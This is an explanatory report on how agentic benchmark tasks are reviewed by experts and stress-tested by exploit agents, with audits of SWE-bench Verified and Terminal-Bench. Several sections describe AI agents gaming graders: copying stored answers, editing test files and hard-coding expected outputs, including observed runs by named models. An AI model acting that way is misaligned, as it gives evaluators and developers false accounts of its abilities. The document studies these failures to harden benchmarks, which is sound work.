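# Expert review and reward-hacking checks for the tasks in agentic benchmarks

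## What is an agentic benchmark task, and how can its grade be wrong?

An agentic benchmark is a set of tasks that measures how well an AI agent gets work done on a computer. The agent is a language model that works over many steps, using tools such as a command line to read files, run programs and act on the results. Earlier benchmarks mostly asked a model questions and compared each answer with a key. An agentic benchmark grades finished work, such as a repaired program or a new file, and many different results can be correct. The grader is usually a program, and graders sometimes make mistakes. Some benchmark teams therefore run two checks on every task. In expert review, a qualified person examines the task for faults. The team also instructs an exploit agent to pass the task without doing the work, to expose weaknesses in the grader.

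### The parts of a task

A small invented task with the following instruction shows what there is to check: "The folder *logs* holds thirty files, one for each day of June. Each file records every request made to a web server that day. Count the requests that ended in a server error each day, and write the thirty counts to *errors.csv*, one day per line."

The environment is the computer the agent works on. Here it is a container, an isolated software copy of a small Linux machine, that holds the log files and the usual command-line programs. The grader is a script that opens *errors.csv* after the agent finishes, checks that the file has thirty lines, and compares the counts for 1, 2 and 3 June with stored correct answers. The task's author also supplies a reference solution, a short program that produces a correct *errors.csv*.

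The harness is the software that starts a fresh container, gives the agent the instruction, keeps a transcript of everything the agent does, runs the grader at the end and records the grade. The agent's score is the share of tasks that it passes.

Published definitions of a task list slightly different parts. Harbor, a framework from the team behind the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, defines a task as an instruction, a container environment and a test script. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) lists the instruction, the reference solution and the grader, which it and many other papers call a "verifier". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the harness that runs the evaluation from the software that lets the model act as an agent, so a score always reflects the model and that software together.

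Many coding benchmarks assemble the same parts from existing software projects. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual method. The builders find a bug report and its fix in a public repository and reset the code to its state before the fix. The bug report becomes the instruction. Tests that failed before the fix and pass after it become the grader, and the agent does not see them. The human fix can serve as the reference solution. This method takes little work, but the developers wrote the tests to check their own fix, not to judge other solutions.

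### False fails and false passes

A false fail occurs when the grader rejects work that satisfies the instruction. Suppose an agent counts the errors correctly and writes the date beside each count, but the grader accepts only the bare number. The grader is wrong to reject this answer because the instruction didn't specify a layout.

Anthropic reports that an audit of Terminal-Bench found tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, although the tests assumed a particular one. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench, the grader marked "96.12" wrong because it expected "96.124991…". Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% there, then 95% after such faults were fixed and the model was run with less restrictive agent software, so the fixes may not account for the whole gain. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes a task that failed correct fixes unless they printed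 a warning in the exact words the developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. The environment can also cause a false fail. Merrill and Shaw (2025), of the Terminal-Bench team, recall a task that required a download from YouTube, whose bot defences kept changing and could break a solution that had worked the day before.

A false pass is the opposite error, in which the grader accepts work that does not do what the instruction asks. It can happen even when the agent is trying to do the task properly. Suppose an agent searches each log line for "500", the usual code for a server error, and so also counts successful requests that were 500 bytes long. If the first three days of June contain no such requests, the file passes however wrong the other 27 counts are, because the test checks only those three days.

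*SWE-ABS* (2026) sorts weak tests of this kind into coverage gaps, where the tests never run the code that the fix affects, and semantic blind spots, where they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. It treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) measured the problem in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark whose tasks experts had reviewed. The official grader ran only the test files that developers had changed along with the original fix. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests on passing fixes from three coding tools, an average of 7.8% proved wrong, and the tools' scores fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points. These fixes caused regressions, meaning they broke functions that had worked before, which an agent can do without trying to game the grader.

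An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Some of these tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on the language model GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues draw two conditions for a sound benchmark from such cases. Outcome validity requires that a pass indicates success at the task. Task validity requires that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to measure.

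### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning the grade without doing the intended task. In the log example, suppose the author left the stored answers inside the container. An agent could copy the three counts the grader checks and fill the other 27 lines with zeros. The grader would pass this file just as it passed the honest miscount, and a person who saw only the grade could not tell the two apart. Someone who read the transcripts usually could, because they would show whether each agent tried to count errors.

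*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates two sources of reward hacking: a scoring rule that accepts behaviour that misses its purpose, and an environment that leaves open a way around the challenge. The invented task has both faults. Its scoring rule is flawed because the grader checks only three days out of thirty, which can be fixed by checking more. Its environment is flawed because the agent can reach the answers, which can be fixed by removing them. Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* says that the structure of the newer task format prevents a similar environment flaw, in which task authors copy the tests into the container image by mistake.

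Researchers who count cases of reward hacking need a rule for telling it from error, and most of them look at what the agent did. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) counts a run as reward hacking if the agent returned a canned answer instead of computing one, or altered the test files, even when the submitted solution later proves correct. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) compares the result that an agent reports with a trusted measurement, but labels a mismatch inconclusive unless there is also evidence of tampering or of access to forbidden data. In control runs with an agent that changed nothing, the two figures still disagreed in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with another, so a rule based only on mismatches would have wrongly counted those runs as reward hacking.

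It is not always clear whether a solution counts as reward hacking. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems along with test files that the agents could read and edit. Some solutions worked on small inputs but returned zero for every large one, because zero was usually right. Gabor and colleagues classified these "heuristic" solutions separately, as undesirable but short of plain reward hacking, and they acknowledge that such a solution may be an agent's best effort at a problem it could not solve.

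Their results also show that reward hacking and false passes overlap only partly. In one run, Google's Gemini altered the test script but submitted a solution that was correct under the original script. In some runs, Anthropic's Claude Code wrote expected answers into its program and still failed the tests it could see. Counting false passes therefore misses some attempts at gaming and includes many honest mistakes.

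### What the two errors do to a score

Say that an agent truly does a share *s* of the tasks. Let *a* be the false-fail rate, the share of truly done tasks that the grader rejects, and let *b* be the false-pass rate, the share of tasks not done that the grader accepts. The passes then come from two places. The grader accepts *s*(1 − *a*) from the work that is right and (1 − *s*)*b* from the work that is wrong, so

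**observed score = *s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)*b***

The relation comes from the statistics of imperfect tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trace the correction based on it to Rogan and Gladen in 1978 and apply it to language models that grade answers. The algebra is the same whether the grader is a model, a person or a test script.

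Take an agent that truly does 60% of the tasks, and a grader that wrongly rejects 10% of correct work. The score then depends on the false-pass rate:

| False-pass rate *b* | Passes from correct work | Passes from wrong work | Observed score | Tasks graded wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 8% |
| 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 18% |

In the middle row, the total is exactly right even though 12% of the tasks have the wrong grade, because six false fails in every hundred tasks cancel six false passes. A believable total is therefore poor evidence that the grader works, and someone has to check individual tasks to find out.

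The errors cancel at only one level of ability, *s* = *b*/(*a* + *b*), which for the middle row is 0.15/0.25, or 0.60. Lee and colleagues show that the grader overstates the success rate of every agent below this point and understates that of every agent above it. With *a* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.15, an agent that truly does 30% of the tasks scores 37.5% and one that does 80% scores 75%, so the real gap of 50 points shrinks to 37.5.

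If both error rates are known and *a* + *b* is less than 1, the true score is *s* = (observed score − *b*)/(1 − *a* − *b*). In practice, people have to estimate the rates from a sample of work checked by hand. The 7.8% found on SWE-bench Verified can't be used as *b*, because it is the share of passing work that was wrong, and *b* is the share of wrong work that passed. A drop of 4.5 points that amounts to 7.8% of the passes implies an average score of about 58%. If the tests rejected no correct work, about 47% of the tasks were not done correctly, and *b* is about 10%.

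The value of *b* depends on the agent as well as the grader. An agent that looks for gaps in the tests will get more of its wrong work accepted than one that merely makes mistakes. Two agents that each correctly complete 60% of the tasks could score 56% and 66% on the same benchmark only because the second games the grader.

### Which error each check looks for

Expert review of benchmark tasks first focused on false fails. When OpenAI organised a review of the coding benchmark SWE-bench in 2024, its own testing had suggested that some tasks were hard or impossible to solve, and that the benchmark therefore understated what models could do. This was a serious fault because OpenAI used the benchmark to watch for risky levels of autonomy. Its two set questions for reviewers were therefore whether the problem description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. It mentioned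 tests that an agent could easily game only as an example of what a reviewer might add in a free-form remark.

The choice also suits what an expert reviewer can do. An expert who compares the instruction with the tests can often spot a requirement that appears in only one of them. To find a false pass, the expert has to imagine incorrect work that the tests would accept, and the possibilities are unlimited. A reference solution helps little with this. Anthropic points out that it proves the task is solvable and the grader is set up correctly. But it is only one example of correct work, so it doesn't show what else the grader would accept.

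An exploit agent searches for ways to cheat a grader, so reviewers don't have to imagine them. Zhong and colleagues call a grader hackable if an agent can earn full reward without genuinely satisfying the instruction, and they tell their agents to find a way to do this. If the agent passes, and a check confirms that it did not simply solve the task, the team has a false pass and a record of how it happened. This method can't find false fails, because an agent told to cheat has no reason to submit honest work. Graders therefore need a separate check for false fails, and a good grader has to satisfy both. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls for tests that ignore unimportant implementation details and also resist shortcut solutions.

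### What rests on the scores

The most visible use of benchmark scores is to compare models. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and readers rank models by differences of a few points, which are smaller than the gap between the top and bottom rows of the table above.

Safety decisions also rely on benchmark results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* says that accurate measurement matters for deployment and safety decisions, and mentions the Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for tracking severe risks from its models. False fails can hide a dangerous ability, and false passes can credit a model with an ability it lacks or make an unnecessary safeguard look necessary.

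Wrong grades matter even more in training, because reinforcement learning uses the same kind of task and grader to supply its reward, and it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good grade. Harbor uses one task format for both benchmarking and training. *Coding or Cheating?* states that training strengthens a trick that earns the reward exactly as it would an honest fix. False fails also do harm. Gabor and colleagues saw much more reward hacking on problems with faulty tests. Some of those tests accepted only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so an honest solution had almost no chance of passing. In training, a task like that would reward an agent for little except gaming it.

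## Why have an expert review every task, and what does the reviewer check?

Reviewing every task matters because a benchmark team can repair or remove only the faulty tasks it knows about. Examining a random sample would save most of the reviewing time and give an estimate of how many tasks are faulty, but it would not show which of the unexamined tasks are faulty. Suppose that 9 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 were faulty. A reviewer who examined 20 tasks at random would find two of the nine on average, and the other seven would stay in the benchmark. Each task is worth 1/89 of the score, or 1.1 percentage points, so those seven could move an agent's score by up to 7.9 points.

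Finding one fault seldom helps a reviewer find the next, because most faults are specific to one task. In one task that the Terminal-Bench team (2026) later corrected, the instruction specified PostgreSQL, but the tests checked for output from Spark SQL, a different database system. Catching this would not help a reviewer notice that another task's time limit was too short. Faults in the shared harness are an exception, because a reviewer can find them by looking at almost any task.

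A single task can also change the order of the leading models. On the corrected version 2.1, the Terminal-Bench team reports 79.3% for Grok 4.5, 78.9% for Opus 4.8 and 78.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by less than the weight of one task. Faulty tasks also matter more as agents improve. If honest work can't pass 5% of the tasks, those tasks make up a tenth of the failures of an agent that scores 50%, and half for one that scores 90%. When the best agents scored about 85% on SWE-bench, Mike Merrill said in Snorkel AI's *A chat with the Terminal-Bench team* that he was not sure the remaining 15% of tasks were well specified.

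Zhu and colleagues do recommend sampling when a team can't practically remove a flaw, such as errors in the stored answers. The team can check a sample to estimate how much the flaw distorts the scores, and publish that estimate alongside the scores.

### Reviewing one task

The reviewer should be someone other than the task's author. Authors know the right answer, so they easily overlook what they have left out of the instruction, as Bercovich (2026) explains in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, drawing on his work as a Terminal-Bench reviewer.

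In the invented task, an agent counts a web server's errors for each day of June. The reviewer first reads the instruction alone and asks whether a competent person could do the work from it. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told reviewers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the code and the bug report but can't ask questions, and not to read the discussion below the bug report, which the agent would not see. This step requires knowledge of the field. A web engineer knows that "server error" means a status code from 500 to 599, so the instruction doesn't have to define it. But it does have to specify whether to write the date beside each count, because the engineer couldn't work that out from experience.

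GPT-5 did worse on *GDPval*, a benchmark of office and professional work, when the tasks gave less context, because it struggled to work out what was missing (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Longer instructions can also cause problems. Bercovich warns that every added detail can introduce an ambiguity or a requirement that the tests fail to check. He also objects to instructions that are mostly about the output format, because agents then fail over a stray dollar sign instead of the real problem.

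Next, the reviewer checks whether the task can be done. Abundant AI's *Task Criteria*, a guide for task writers, requires two automatic checks that don't need an expert. The grader must reject an untouched environment and accept the reference solution. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0* in Inspect Evals, the UK government's evaluation library, a model told to run the reference solution sometimes fails to do so. The library therefore includes a way to run the solution script without a model.

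An expert has to read the reference solution even if it passes. Suppose the solution to the log task discards duplicate entries because its author knows that one server recorded every request twice. If the logs contain no sign of this, an agent has no fair way to find out. Bercovich therefore expects the reference solution to a repair task to investigate the system and find the fault before fixing it. A script that goes straight to the fix may depend on knowledge that only the author has. The reviewer also has to consider solutions that work differently from the reference. The Terminal-Bench team found eight tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 whose resource limits kept at least one valid approach from finishing reliably.

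The reviewer then compares the tests with the instruction, looking for requirements that appear only in the tests. According to OpenAI's instructions, the most common problem is a test that relies on a function name, variable name or error message that the original developers introduced in their fix. Bercovich has seen tests check that a particular software library was installed when the task never asked for it. He also describes a harder case, a task about who may perform which operations on a Linux machine. Some tests tried the operations, and others inspected the permission settings directly. Only someone who knows Linux well can tell whether different settings would give the right people the same access. One such mistake is enough to spoil a Terminal-Bench task, because an agent gets no credit unless it passes every test.

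The reviewer also checks whether the tests accept incomplete work. In the log task, any careful reviewer should notice the 27 unchecked days, but it may take a web engineer to think of adding successful 500-byte requests to the days that the grader checks, because a crude search would miscount them. Bercovich recommends testing on examples that the instruction doesn't give. When the agent has to add a feature to an existing program, he also recommends testing the feature with a clean copy of the program's original code, in case the agent's other changes caused the pass.

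Some tasks have no clear threshold between passing and failing. Bercovich wrote one in which the agent trains a model that represents words as lists of numbers. A standard way to check such a model is to take the numbers for "queen", subtract "woman", add "man" and look for "king" among the nearest words. He ran the task 25 times, and "king" ranked anywhere from 1st to 40th. A strict threshold would fail sound models by chance, and a loose one would be a poor measure of quality. He was never satisfied with any version of the test.

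The reviewer also checks whether the task will behave the same way over time. The checklist by Zhu and colleagues calls for stated software versions and an environment that does not change after release. Terminal-Bench 2.0 supplied fixed container images, but its agents had internet access, and outside dependencies later changed in nine tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, had broken because real websites had changed. A team can catch much of this without an expert by regularly rerunning the reference solution.

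Finally, the reviewer reads transcripts of agents that failed. Bercovich runs an agent about five times and looks at what the failures have in common to decide whether the task is hard or unfair. In one case GPT-5 got stuck in an interactive text editor that it had opened but couldn't operate, which was the agent's own failure. Zhu and colleagues also look for odd patterns across tasks. If agents keep failing a task that looks easy, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on difficult tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut.

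### How OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified

The best-known review of this kind covered SWE-bench, whose tasks come from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI had found that many tests were too specific or unrelated to the reported bug, many bug reports were too vague, and the environments were sometimes so hard to set up that tests failed whatever the agent did. The task whose tests required an exactly worded warning also had an unclear bug report. Its writer had noticed that the program ignored a setting and ended by asking whether he was missing something, so a reader couldn't tell whether the behaviour was a mistake or intended.

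In 2024 OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators and 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks and used them to test people applying to be reviewers. The developers did not have to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code. Three of them reviewed each task separately.

The form asked two main questions, each with four levels of severity:

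| Severity | Is the bug report specific enough? | Would the tests pass all reasonable solutions? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a solution must do | Yes, the tests cover every possible solution |
| 1 | There are gaps, but also a sensible reading | They cover most, but may miss unusual ones |
| 2 | It is vague, and success is hard to define | They may reject perfectly reasonable solutions |
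| 3 | It is almost impossible to understand without more information | They are too narrow or too broad, or test something else |

Reviewers had to explain each of these two labels in at least 100 characters. They also estimated how long the fix would take an experienced engineer, reported any other major problem, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

OpenAI combined the three sets of labels by using the most severe label for each question. It removed every task with a combined label of 2 or 3 on either question, and every task with another major problem. A single reviewer could therefore rule out a task. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague bug reports and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, which left about 540. To make a set of 500, it kept as many as it could of the tasks whose bugs would take more than an hour to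 fix and chose the rest at random.

The veto rule discards many sound tasks to catch more faulty ones. Suppose that three reviewers each notice a real fault 60% of the time and wrongly flag a sound task 10% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can remove a task, only 6% of the faulty tasks survive, but the team loses 27% of the sound ones. If removal takes two votes, the team loses only 3% of the sound tasks, but 35% of the faulty ones survive. A team that has more tasks than it needs can accept the veto's larger loss of sound tasks. OpenAI acknowledged that its filtering was probably overzealous, so the 68.3% of SWE-bench tasks it removed is not an estimate of how many were faulty.

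The reviewers often disagreed. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) analysed the labels that OpenAI published using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It reports 0.41 for the tests. For the bug reports, it gives 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another. A common minimum for trustworthy labels is 0.67.

Oliva and colleagues also tried to repeat the exercise. Seven software engineering researchers spent a week studying OpenAI's labels and then reviewed 840 similar tasks, with two people on each. The work took seven weeks and about 882 hours, and agreement never reached the minimum. It was relatively high on the tests in the week when most tasks came from a project the reviewers had already discussed in depth, and lowest in a week when they reviewed a project whose subject they didn't know well. Oliva and colleagues conclude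 that large reviews like this need developers who work on each project. They were arguing for an automatic replacement, but their result fits with what the review requires, because a reviewer who can read a test just by knowing Python still has to know the project to say which other solutions would be reasonable.

With the best open-source agent software, OpenAI's model GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the reviewed set, SWE-bench Verified. The reviewed set had a larger share of easy tasks, which could have explained the rise, so OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Scores still rose within each group, most clearly in the two easiest, as one would expect if the review had removed impossible tasks from every difficulty level.

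Other teams have since adopted the procedure. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, used OpenAI's guidelines with 68 reviewers and kept 1,632 of 2,456 tasks. *MobileDev-Bench* (2026) kept 407 of 541 tasks from mobile apps. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) still judges tasks by how clear the description is and whether the tests are adequate. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* puts the error rate remaining after OpenAI's review at 5–10%.

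### Terminal-Bench from 1.0 to 2.0

The Terminal-Bench team could improve its own tasks, whereas SWE-bench's reviewers could only keep or discard existing ones. The team released version 1.0 in May 2025, and users soon found problems, including the task that required a download from YouTube. Merrill says in the Snorkel AI interview that some tasks were impossible and others had arbitrary thresholds. An agent could train a model that did well on the data it could check and still fail the final test because of random noise. He also describes tasks that were sound but not worth including, such as a "Hello World" exercise that the team had added for debugging and that every good model passed.

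For version 2.0, which the team released in November 2025, Merrill and his colleague Alex Shaw went through a checklist for every task and ran many agents on it. According to Snorkel AI's summary of the method, reviewers judged whether each task was reproducible, well specified and solvable. Merrill and Shaw say that language models helped with the verification, and an exploit agent also tried to cheat on each task. Shaw called the work "excruciating". Human review took an average of three hours per task, or about 267 hours for the whole set. Oliva and colleagues estimate that the SWE-bench review took about 2,265 hours, with three people spending a total of 80 minutes per task.

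The team wanted 100 tasks but stopped at 89 because the others did not meet its standard. Merrill told Snorkel AI that every task was now possible and that the highest achievable score was close to 100%. This was too optimistic, since the team corrected 28 of the 89 tasks six months later.

The Terminal-Bench team has since spread the reviewing across more people and repeated it after release. For version 3.0, a reviewer and a senior reviewer examine each task, and the process also includes automatic checks and trial runs by agents. The team says that experts in the relevant field check whether the instruction agrees with the grader and whether the task is realistic. In a call for contributions, it states that a solution should pass if and only if it correctly completes the task. In version 4.0, the team fixed another 19 tasks and removed 8. It now numbers releases by what users must do about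 their old results. Users must run the agents again after a change to the agent's environment, but only need to regrade the saved work after a change to the grader.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Each of these teams had to write its own list of questions. Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for any team to use. They drew on a study of 17 widely used benchmarks, faults that others had reported, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has one part for each of their two conditions, task validity and outcome validity, and a third for how a team reports its results.

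The ten items on task validity concern the tools, the environment and the set-up. They include whether the team clears all data from earlier tasks, whether the agent is cut off from the correct answers, and whether an automatic solver shows that the task works. The items on outcome validity depend on the kind of grader. If the grader looks for a phrase in the agent's reply, it should handle "not" correctly and reject a reply that lists every possible answer. If the grader runs tests on code, somebody should verify the tests, and the team should measure how much of the code the tests run. If the grader inspects the final state of a system, it should accept every state that a correct solution could produce and check that the agent did not alter anything else.

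Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven benchmarks had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short in reporting, and eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their own design. These are some of the faults, apart from the empty responses that passed on τ-bench:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on measured performance |
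|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | The grader accepts replies that list every possible answer | Overstated by 40% |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can alter the tests | An agent can score 100% with no task done |
| KernelBench (programs for graphics processors) | The test inputs vary in value but not in shape or memory layout | Overstated by about 31% |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader ignores irrelevant extra text, and nobody had validated its LLM judge | Overstated by 1.4–5.2% |
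| OSWorld (browser section) | Websites changed after release | Understated by 28% |

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench while it was still in development. This benchmark tests whether an agent can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader treated a pause command in the database's log as proof of success, even if the database had never run the command. This overstated performance by 32.5%. A programmer without some knowledge of the attack could easily miss the mistake. The other fault came to light when agents succeeded at another kind of attack suspiciously often in trial runs. They were supposed to make the website contact a server, but they could reach the server directly. Closing this route lowered success rates by 10%.

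Zhu and colleagues give one point for each item that a benchmark satisfies, so the total is a poor measure of how wrong agents' scores on the benchmark are. SWE-Lancer failed the item on isolating the agent from the tests, and that alone allowed an agent to get a perfect score without doing any work. Most items also describe the benchmark as a whole, so a team can truthfully say that people verified its tests even if some of the tests are still wrong. Someone has to go through the tasks one at a time to find those tests.

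Some teams now use the checklist to assess their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests agents on scientific machine-learning problems, goes through all three parts and identifies the lack of a comparison with human researchers as its main gap. Early trial runs had exposed shortcuts, which the team closed.

### Tasks written by experts for the test

Much of the reviewers' work on SWE-bench arose because the benchmark reused tests written for one particular fix and bug reports written for colleagues who knew the project and could ask questions. A benchmark team can avoid both problems by asking experts to write new tasks specifically for the benchmark.

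OpenAI had experts write the 1,320 tasks in GDPval (Patwardhan et al.), which cover 44 occupations, including law, nursing and manufacturing. The experts had at least four years of experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. Applicants had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than one in ten contributed tasks to the full set. For each task, an expert wrote a request based on real work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished piece of work as the reference solution.

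Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A language model first flagged possible problems, such as missing files or a task that was too simple, but the experts decided what to change. A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's rules. Someone from the same occupation then judged whether it was typical of the job and whether another member of the profession could do it with the information given. Another expert worked with the task's author until it was good enough. GDPval's reviewers could have the author rewrite a vague task, whereas the SWE-bench reviewers had to discard it.

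Even so, the experts who later graded the work considered only about 89% of the tasks well specified, with 8% underspecified and the rest overspecified. Hiring experts to write tasks also costs far more than automatically searching public code for them, and Patwardhan and colleagues list the expense among the benchmark's limitations. But new tasks are less likely to have appeared in a model's training data. OpenAI acknowledges that models have probably seen SWE-bench's tasks because the projects they come from are public. GDPval loses some of this advantage for the 220 tasks whose requests and files OpenAI has published.

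GDPval's main grading method also has no test scripts for a reviewer to check. Experts compare an agent's work with a human professional's, without being told who produced each, and say which is better. They can accept a good solution that nobody expected, which a fixed test might reject. But each comparison took more than an hour on average, and agreement between two experts judging the same work was only 71%.

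## How many faulty tasks survive expert review?

Experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 before release. Later audits still found faults in at least 82 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks and in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks.

### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, so it examined the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person.

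The largest group, 35.5% of the audited tasks, had tests that were too strict because they required details of one particular fix. One example comes from Pylint, which checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix added a function called *get_annotation*, and the tests import that function by name, although the name isn't in the bug report. If an agent corrects the diagrams but names its function something else, the test file can't load and the agent fails the task.

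Another 18.8% had tests for features that the instruction leaves out. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the developers had fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The instruction describes only one of them, a missing root of zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI saw models correctly fix that problem and then fail the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% of the audited tasks had other faults.

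### From 138 tasks to 500

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because a model kept failing them. Faulty tests cause failures, so this sample was bound to contain a higher share of faults than the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the full 500. That share is a minimum, because any faults among the other 362 tasks would raise it. The audit was also unlikely to find false passes, because a test that accepts wrong work does not make a model fail.

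Even this minimum was higher than Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. For that estimate, Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, examined 40 of the 85 tasks that all of the top five submissions had failed. They judged 14 invalid and extended that rate to other tasks that few or none of the five had solved. They judged strictly to get an upper bound, for example counting a task as invalid because its bug report mentioned negative hours but its tests also checked negative minutes. OpenAI had more engineers look at each task, which may be one reason it found more faults.

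*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) checked all 500 tasks for tests that were too strict. Two language models from different companies reviewed each task's instruction and tests, and a task counted as flagged only if both models flagged it. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On average, 31% of the top 30 submissions solved a flagged task, and 88% solved an unflagged one. The models flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the submissions solved. A rate measured on failed tasks would therefore be misleading if applied to the whole benchmark.

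| Audit of SWE-bench Verified | Tasks examined | Judged faulty | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 that five leading submissions all failed | 14 | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | about 82 | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500, using two language models | 117 | 23%, strict tests only |

An agent can sometimes pass a faulty task. If no agent could pass the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. But on 1 September 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests language models, listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%. That is about 15 failures, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82. An agent can pass a test that is too strict by guessing the required name or wording, following the project's conventions, or remembering the original fix from its training data. Such a test lowers the score of an agent that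 fixes the bug in another way, and favors one that happens to know what the test requires.

### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Within months of its release, Terminal-Bench 2.0 had more than 50 open user reports of faulty tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe finding faults in 28 tasks, or 31% of the benchmark, and correcting them in version 2.1. The AI company Z.ai had already identified 11 of these, other public reports covered 5, and their own audit identified 14, with some overlap between the sources.

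In 16 of the tasks, the instruction didn't match the tests. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed after release. In 8, the environment or its limits on memory, time or processing power could stop a correct solution from working reliably. Some tasks had more than one kind of fault.

The Terminal-Bench team's own announcement counts nine tasks with changed dependencies, not 12. It also differs on the database task whose instruction and tests named different systems. According to Buchanan and colleagues, that task was faulty because its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, which the instruction did not mention.

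Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, with the largest gain for Opus 4.6 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software. Based on the published pass rates, the changes to all 28 tasks add about 4.2 points to the average agent's score, and five of the tasks account for 3.4 of those points. On each of these five, the average pass rate rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, because agents had often produced valid solutions that the old graders rejected. On one of them, *polyglot-c-py*, the team changed only the tests, and the pass rate rose from 5% to 80%.

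Pass rates fell on ten tasks. Most of these drops are small and could be due to chance, but the largest, from 53.3% to 36.7% on *overfull-hbox*, exposed false passes. A broken environment had left that task's grader without the correct answer to compare work against, so it accepted work that the repaired grader rejects.

### Why the ranking hardly changed

The order of the 19 agents stayed almost the same. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. If *n* agents are ranked without ties and *d* is the number of places that each one moves, then

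**ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))**

The Spearman correlation between the two rankings of the 19 agents was 0.958, which means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48. A typical agent therefore moved one or two places, and none moved more than three.

A fault that affects every agent equally changes their scores but not their order. Imagine that 10% of a benchmark's tasks are impossible for everyone. Two agents that could otherwise do 70% and 60% of the tasks would score 63% and 54%. Both scores are too low, but the better agent is still ahead. The Terminal-Bench results roughly follow this pattern. The straight line that best fits them is

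**new score = 2.1 + 1.04 × old score**

so an agent with 50% on version 2.0 would be expected to score about 54% on version 2.1. The comparison also included small, weak models along with the leading ones. Repairing a few tasks could not move a weak model past the leaders, and these large gaps help to keep the correlation high.

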